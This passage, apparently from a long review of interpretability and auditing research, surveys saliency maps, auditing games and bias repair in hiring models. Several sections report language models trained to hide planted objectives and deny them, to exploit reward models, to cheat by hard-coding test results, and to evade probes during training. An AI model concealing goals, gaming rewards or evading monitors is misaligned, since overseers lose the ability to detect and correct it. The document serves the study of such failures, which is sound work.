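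They then tried three kinds of explanation. Four feature-attribution methods produced saliency maps. TCAV measured how strongly a class's score depended on a concept, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist", which the user had to define with example images. Influence functions ranked the training images by how much each affected the model's error on a given test image.

Three measures described how reliable each method was. For saliency maps, each measure is a similarity score between two maps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 count as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

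- The known-signal measure compares a flawed model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. It compares a flawed model's maps of those images with a normal model's. A high score is bad, because nothing in the maps would warn her.
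- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of tagged images. A high score is bad here too, because a sound model's map then looks like a flawed one's.

On the hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored in these ranges:

| Measure | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

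The maps showed the tag fairly well to someone who already suspected it, but they failed to show the blur. They also made sound models look suspect. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the map that marks only the tag, although these models did not use the tag.

The evidence is less clear on whether the maps would alert an engineer who doesn't suspect a flaw. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they wouldn't. Yet with the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for cause for concern, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the flawed and sound models' maps did differ. An engineer with no sound copy of her model couldn't make that comparison, though, and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much.

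TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripe if the user tested those concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms. It struggled with the blur even when the user tested for it. If the user tested only medical concepts such as the wrist, a statistical test couldn't distinguish flawed models from normal ones. A related method proposes concepts automatically by segmenting images, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripe or the blur. Influence functions helped only a user who started from an image with the planted signal and noticed that the most influential training images had it too.

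The successes are less useful than they look because they all require the user to suspect the right signal. Someone who suspects the tag can add it to a few hundred images and count how many the model then classifies differently. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm the flaw. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it works equally well for the blur.

Similarity scores might miss ways in which explanations help people, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without one kind of explanation. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The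 median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject the flawed model. Without a warning, people with saliency maps or TCAV rated the flawed model 3 and the normal one 4, while people with no explanation rated both 4. The explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and doubt that mild probably wouldn't stop a release.

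Nobody in these tests was trying to deceive the inspector, but Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that people can easily make explanations misleading.

### Evidence that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised the similarity measures. The units differ between kinds of explanation, so an inspector can't use the measures to compare saliency maps with, say, influence functions. The measures also barely distinguished perfect saliency maps from random ones. In a test with invented maps, the perfect ones scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure and the random ones 0.996. The measures did distinguish perfect from random rankings of training images.

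In their own test, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is chance.

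The idea comes from information theory. Let $p$ be the distribution of explanations that flawed models produce and $q$ the distribution for sound models. The average loss of the best possible classifier, in bits, is

$$1 - D_{\text{JS}}(p, q),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues' classifiers were often too inaccurate for their loss to estimate this quantity, so they report accuracy instead.

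Accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the pictures, the signal and the kind of explanation. On one set of pictures, the classifier used saliency maps to classify models as flawed or not with at least 98% accuracy. It was this accurate even when the picture didn't contain the planted signal and belonged to a class that the flaw didn't affect, and a person looking at those maps would see nothing obviously wrong.

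So explanations can contain evidence of a flaw, even if Adebayo and colleagues' participants had no way of using that evidence. However, the classifier had learned from 70 models with exactly the same flaw as the test models. Few inspectors have such a collection, and one who did would know enough about the flaw to test for it directly. The result would be much stronger if a classifier trained on models that relied on tags and stripes could recognise one that relied on a blur.

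### A language model with a hidden objective

Flaws in language models can be harder to define than a tag on an X-ray, and a model may deny them when asked. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game designed to reproduce this difficulty for human inspectors.

Developers train chatbots partly to score well with a reward model, a second model that rates answers by imitating human judgements. Anthropic's researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to treat these errors as real and to exploit 47 of them. It then also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned to pursue high scores in general. The researchers also trained it never to disclose this.

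Four teams of researchers who didn't know how the model had been made then investigated it. They had to explain a strange behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a savoury dish, and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward model's errors. They could then read the list of behaviours in that data or ask the model for it. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

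Access to the model's internals also seemed to help. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to training text about reward-model errors. Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the autoencoder may not have revealed anything hidden in the model.

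The sparse autoencoder did better when the inspector started from the odd behaviour. A search for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returned only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which a search of the training data can't show.

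The game had only four teams, and they differed in their access to the model, so their results can't be used to separate the value of the internals from the value of the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from these results. It also warns that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents, which can start over each time. An agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time, and often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But they had used this game to develop the agents,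 so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one flawed model isn't enough to establish whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some flatter the user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

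The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method trains a model on discreet answers, and the stronger one also penalises example confessions. Combining these methods across fourteen behaviours gave 56 models.

The inspector was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

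Five of the tools used the model's internals. Three of these were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two tools altered the activations to push the model towards honesty or towards confessing.

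Averaged over these five tools, the agent's success rate changed as follows compared with chat alone:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

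Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Much of the loss came from the tool that pushed models towards honesty. The agent succeeded in 22.3% of all runs with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. These figures imply that the other four white-box tools raised success by about three points on average.

The best black-box tools raised the success rate by far more. One makes the model continue a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and another forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These tools didn't help when the agent had to operate them itself, but when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% respectively.

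Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents, where the plain-text tool with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may well write another when given an empty prompt.

The tools ranked in the same order in individual cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with either the plain-text tool or the forced openings, each used with a helper. No white-box tool revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when a tool made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the models treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism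 in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

The comparison between black-box and white-box tools wasn't perfectly even. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens didn't count tool output, and the most successful black-box tools had a second model to write prompts for them. But Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including six of the 14 in the only group where white-box tools helped. The model that was sceptical of regulation was one of those six. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't show how often a tool would lead an inspector to report a flaw in a sound model.

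Black-box tools had limits too. On models trained on conversations and then strongly trained against confessing, nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful, and the best added only 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these training methods best resembles how future models might acquire flaws. They also cite an earlier game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

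### Why a working tool may not help

Before running the agent, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools produced such evidence but still didn't help the agent, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents often used their tools poorly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain-text tool without a helper, they never tried it. When they forced the model's opening words, they often chose ones it would probably have produced anyway.

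Tools could also distract the agent. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. In another configuration, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had held with the model. After reading them, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with chat alone. The summaries helped it find models that defer to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

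Sometimes the agent saw the right evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was faking its solutions.

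Because of this gap, testing a tool on its own can exaggerate how much it would help an inspector. Cardozo and colleagues' scores have this problem because they measure what a specially trained classifier can extract from an explanation. The gap also depends on the inspector. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

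### Describing activations in words

Raw output from white-box tools is long and noisy, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter it heavily before their agent could use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Kantamneni, kitft and colleagues, proposes a tool that writes ordinary sentences. The tool, a natural-language autoencoder, consists of two language models. The describer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into text, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training brings $R(V(h))$ as close as possible to $h$.

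This design avoids the problem that nobody can check a description of an activation directly, since nobody knows what the activation encodes. *Natural language autoencoders*, the Anthropic post that introduced the method, tests a description by whether the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. If it can, the description must contain information about the activation. A person could still misread that information, because the reconstructor might rely on phrases that mean something different to a human reader.

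*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that natural-language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders all helped agents in earlier auditing games. Researchers had planted the behaviours in those games by training models on narrow sets of examples, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the same three tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

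The CHIVE system finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and works out its causes by editing the prompt. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. An AI investigator reads the answers, picks a surprising behaviour and runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it changes part of the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script that included a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, max and min, multiplies max by a random fraction, rounds down and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the rounded product is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 answers misstated the range.

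When the investigator renamed max and min as a and b and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered it, while neutral names such as multiplier and offset suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested rather than working through the arithmetic. This is a shortcut, like recognising wolves by the snow, and the investigator found it without looking inside the model.

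Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to test the tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The true cases were edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and the false cases were those that had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors saw only the conversation and the edit, while others could also use one of the three tools up to five times.

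The test on Gemma had 1,294 cases. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true case a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
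| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, or when predictors could make more tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool and found nothing that helped.

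People connected with Anthropic did most of this research on language models, so the results aren't independent of one another. But Karvonen had led earlier work on activation oracles, and Anthropic developed the natural-language autoencoder, so neither had much reason to exaggerate the tools' failure.

The predictors did change some of their answers because of the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented this limitation, so the predictor correctly became more confident that reminding Gemma that the chatbot had to write replies wouldn't change its recommendation.

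In another case, Gemma looked up a streamer called xqc, whom the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false cases but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

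The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 edits that had changed a behaviour. They think the tools did better in the auditing games because a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an inspector can search for anything out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour tends to be something in the conversation itself, such as the name of a variable, so it doesn't stand out.

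Predictors could read activations but couldn't change anything. Karvonen and colleagues imposed this restriction because a predictor that could edit the prompt would get the answer, and one that could alter the activations would come close. The test needed this restriction, but it rules out the kind of evidence that was most convincing in the 2025 auditing game, where researchers switched features on and off and saw the effect on the omelette recipe. Someone inspecting a real model could do the same. So CHIVE's result counts against reading activations, but it doesn't show how much an inspector could learn by altering them.

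Anyone who can run the model could also answer every question in the test by trying the edited prompt, so black-box testing is plainly the better method for these questions. White-box tools would be more valuable for causes that no edit can isolate, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic has used interpretability tools for that kind of question in its published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. CHIVE can't test the tools on questions whose answers are unknown, but the tools' failure on questions with known answers is a reason to trust them less in those cases.

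Some researchers see these tools mainly as a source of ideas for other methods to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team gave a short description of each behaviour to two older Claude models that couldn't have seen the published explanations. For every behaviour, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An inspector who wants ideas about a specific behaviour could therefore start by asking a language model to guess. The team still sees a use for the tools in scanning many conversations for anything unusual and in investigating models with planted quirks.

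## Controlled experiments: repairing a model through its internals

An engineer who already suspects what is wrong with a model has an easier task than the inspectors in the auditing games. She needs to stop the model from relying on the flaw without damaging anything else. White-box access may help her more than it helped them, because she can change the model's activations as well as read them. But she can also collect better data and retrain, so any repair through the internals has to be compared with that option.

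### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed an early method of this kind. A person marks the parts of each input that the model should ignore, and training then penalises the model for responding to them. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if someone has marked input $d$ of example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises

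$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\ln\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \ln\hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second grows when a small change to a marked input would change the model's probabilities, and the third keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. In a linear model, the gradient in the second term is proportional to the marked input's weight, so minimizing that term shrinks the weight.

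To test the method, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the square's shade revealed the digit. Every 3 had a square of brightness 180, and every 7 had one of brightness 80. In the test pictures, the shades were random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares.

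They also combined flower measurements with breast tumour measurements, so that a model could predict the answer from either. An ordinary network averaged 92% on test data, but only 81% when the flower measurements were missing. When those measurements were marked, accuracy was almost the same with or without them.

A developer can't rely on held-out data to choose $\lambda_1$, the strength of the penalty, if that data contains the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend a strength that makes the first two terms of the loss about equal.

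In the digit experiment, however, anyone who could mark the squares could instead have repainted them in random shades and retrained the network. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked inputs because people's marks may be imprecise. That is a good reason when the marks are rough, but it doesn't apply to this experiment because the marks were exact.

Another version of the method doesn't need marks. It trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first relied on most, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits, the second model recovered the normal accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

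Marking inputs is harder when each means little by itself, as with single pixels or the numbers that represent a word. Signs of gender in a biography may also be spread over names, pronouns and many other words. A person might find it easier to mark a few features inside the network.

### Deleting gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a method they call SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. The final test used equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

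The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, whose activations they had broken into features with sparse autoencoders. SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Read the passages that activate each of these features most strongly, and the words whose probability changes most without it. Judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
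3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, refit the linear layer on the original biographies.

For the first step, let $m(x)$ be the classifier's loss on biography $x$. The effect of a feature $a$ is

$$m(x \mid a \text{ set to } 0) - m(x).$$

Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues estimated them from gradients. They found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant. One of the 55 responded to words associated with women in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband". They kept a feature that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

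The next table gives results on the balanced test, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50 means no relation. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Twenty task-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
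| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then refitting | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Linear layer trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the model's reliance on gender. The features the researchers chose by judgement also compared well with features chosen using labels. When they instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, average accuracy was the same but accuracy on the worst group was lower.

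SHIFT depended on interpretable features. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying it to individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Human raters gave the 30 most influential neurons an average interpretability score of 36 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the 30 most influential features.

### Whether understanding or labels did the work

The last row of the table gives the result for last-layer retraining, which doesn't require understanding any features. The developer freezes every layer except the last, then fits that layer to data in which the shortcut no longer works. This classifier was right for 91.9% of the worst group, compared with 89.0% for SHIFT with refitting. A developer who can find enough examples of female professors and male nurses therefore has little reason to interpret features.

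Reweighting groups is another simple repair. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, the developer minimises

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\text{loss}_i,$$

which gives each of the four groups the same total influence. With 450 male and 50 female professors, each woman counts nine times as much as each man. With no female professors, there is nothing to reweight. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier repairs need some labelled data in which the shortcut predicts the label less well than the intended signal does.

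SHIFT can be used when nobody has those labels, because an understanding of the model's internals takes their place. One proposed use is for tasks where each class comes from a different source, such as when one hospital supplies most of the images of a disease. The advantage is fairly narrow, though, because a developer who knows that gender is the problem can often find at least a few counterexamples.

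The experiment's design also favoured the method. Marks and colleagues had built the shortcut themselves, so they knew about gender when they judged the features. Someone who didn't know might still have noticed so many features for pronouns and female names, but a less obvious shortcut would be harder to recognise. For the worst-performing group, a simpler method that compared each biography with 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", achieved more than half of the improvement from the original classifier to the best result. The comparison left out the even simpler repair of removing names and pronouns from the biographies before training.

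In concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, developers identify directions in the activations that represent an unwanted concept and remove them while they fine-tune the model. The model can't use the concept to fit the new data, so it has to learn another way to do the task. The refitting step in SHIFT works similarly. It trained the classifier again on the same misleading biographies, but with the gender features removed. The classifier learned more about professions, and the worst group's accuracy rose from 76% to 89%.

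### Bias in realistic hiring prompts

A repair that works on a small classifier with a planted shortcut might fail on a large model that acquired its bias in ordinary training. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied language models deciding whether to interview job applicants. They gave the models real résumés from information technology, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a long statement about equal opportunity.

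In simple prompts, the warnings kept racial gaps below 2 percentage points in the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its careers page. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

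The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had racial gaps, of 6 to 9 points, when the prompt included a description of Meta. The gaps vanished when the models had to give reasons before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the description's statements about diversity, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected of causing the gaps, made little difference.

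Reading the models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her long experience and leadership, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, citing his government background and lack of modern technology experience.

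The researchers also looked for warning signs in the models' internals. Among models that seemed unbiased in simple tests, those with more race and gender features influencing their decisions tended to show more bias in realistic tests. But the researchers had tested few models and could have run the analysis in many ways, so they drew no strong conclusion. Attempts to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results. They found the bias by submitting the same résumé under different names, which anyone can do without access to a model's internals.

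### Moving activations to the midpoint

For the repair, Karvonen and Marks did use the internals of the four open models. They began with a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, labelled by the race and gender of the person described, and averaged each model's activations for each group. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the averages for two groups at one layer, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each number in the activations. They computed a scaled difference, dividing one number at a time, and shortened or lengthened it to length 1:

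$$\tilde{d} = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{d}}{\lVert\tilde{d}\rVert}.$$

The direction $u$ roughly represents the difference between the groups. An activation's position along it is its dot product with $u$, and the midpoint between the two groups' positions is

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+\cdot u + r_-\cdot u\right).$$

When the model later reads a résumé, the edit moves each activation $v$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint:

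$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u.$$

The edit does this for race and gender at every layer and every token.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The average is $(4, 3)$ for scenarios about White people and $(1, 1)$ for scenarios about Black people, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The difference between the averages is $(3, 2)$. Dividing each number by its standard deviation gives $(3, 4)$, and rescaling to length 1 gives the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation's position along this direction is its dot product with $(0.6, 0.8)$. The group averages have positions 4.8 and 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.1. A new résumé produces the activation $(5, 2)$, whose position is 4.6, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. The edit therefore subtracts $1.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2)$, leaving $(4.1, 0.8)$, whose position is 3.1.

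A cruder edit would set the position to zero. In the example, zero is well outside the range between the two groups, so the later layers would receive an activation unlike those they usually process. Karvonen and Marks found that this edit badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, which sometimes stopped giving valid answers.

Even the midpoint edit leaves traces of the groups. In the example, it moves the two averages to $(2.98, 1.64)$ and $(2.02, 2.36)$. These points have the same position along $u$ but still differ, because the scaling turned $u$ away from the line that joins them. A probe that used another direction could still tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks were only trying to stop race and gender from affecting the models' decisions.

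By that standard the edit worked. Gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases, and to less than 2.5 points in all of them. This is a considerable improvement on earlier work that they cite, in which a similar edit roughly halved racial bias and didn't carry over well to prompts with a different layout. The cost depended on the model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting, all in per cent:

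| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That can't easily explain the smallest model's rise of 13.5 points. If two equally large groups have acceptance rates 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher increases the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone. With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance never changed by more than 1.8 points, so testing on those prompts alone would not have revealed this side effect.

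### Proxies and fairness

The hiring experiments again relied mainly on labels. They took from interpretability research the idea that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the activations, and used labelled scenarios to find the relevant direction. This did not require anyone to interpret a feature or explain how the models reached their decisions.

An employer could close the gap between the paired résumés more simply by removing names and pronouns. The two versions would then be identical, and the model's general ability wouldn't change. This repair fails if other details reveal the same information, so Karvonen and Marks tested one such detail by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. For some candidates the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and for others it was Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White.

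The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. In this test and another that described General Motors as a highly selective employer, racial gaps reached 7.6 points, and the edit usually reduced them to less than 2.5. The direction came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the edit had generalised to a new proxy for race. This generalisation is the best argument for making the repair inside the model.

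Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways. They take the success of the race edit as evidence that the models had inferred race. That is plausible, but the gap would also shrink if the edit made a model less sensitive to résumés in general. Repeating the test with an edit along an unrelated direction would help rule that out.

Closing these gaps doesn't settle whether the hiring is fair. Like a lender's model that ignores ethnicity but uses postcode, a hiring model that ignores race can still select one group for interview more often, for instance if the other group has had less access to training that the employer requires. Whether the employer should address that is a question about justice, which researchers can't answer from directions in the model's activations.

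Removing an attribute can also do harm. In Deck and colleagues' example of college admissions, a test score may predict success differently in different groups. A hospital that used an edited model to interpret symptoms would also lose information about sex that a doctor needs. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or White and gender as male or female, so their results don't show how well the edit would work for other groups, or for age or disability.

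### Training against probes

An edit of this kind has to run every time someone uses the model. Developers can instead train the model until a probe no longer detects the unwanted property. But the model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour, which would leave the developer with neither a repair nor a working detector. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

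A study from September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, tested how serious this danger is. Researchers in Zurich and Tübingen started with two models that readily answered harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been stripped out, and the other was an early Mistral model without safeguards. They trained probes on the activations for 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Each training step then had the model write new answers, scored every token with the probes, and adjusted the model to reduce

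$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{k}\max\left(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\right) \;+\; \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the answers, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $z_k$ is the score from probe $k$, which is positive if the probe detects harm. The first term reaches zero when every score is $-1$ or lower. The second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

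When the researchers left the probes unchanged, the first term fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the models' activations. For example, if harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2, and training lowers every score by 3, the new scores are −1 and −5. The old probe, with its boundary at 0, now detects nothing, although the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before and a new probe with its boundary at −3 would separate them perfectly.

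The researchers therefore tried updating the probes after every training step. The probes turned by as much as 90 degrees as the activations changed. Harmfulness fell substantially, while general ability stayed close to its original level.

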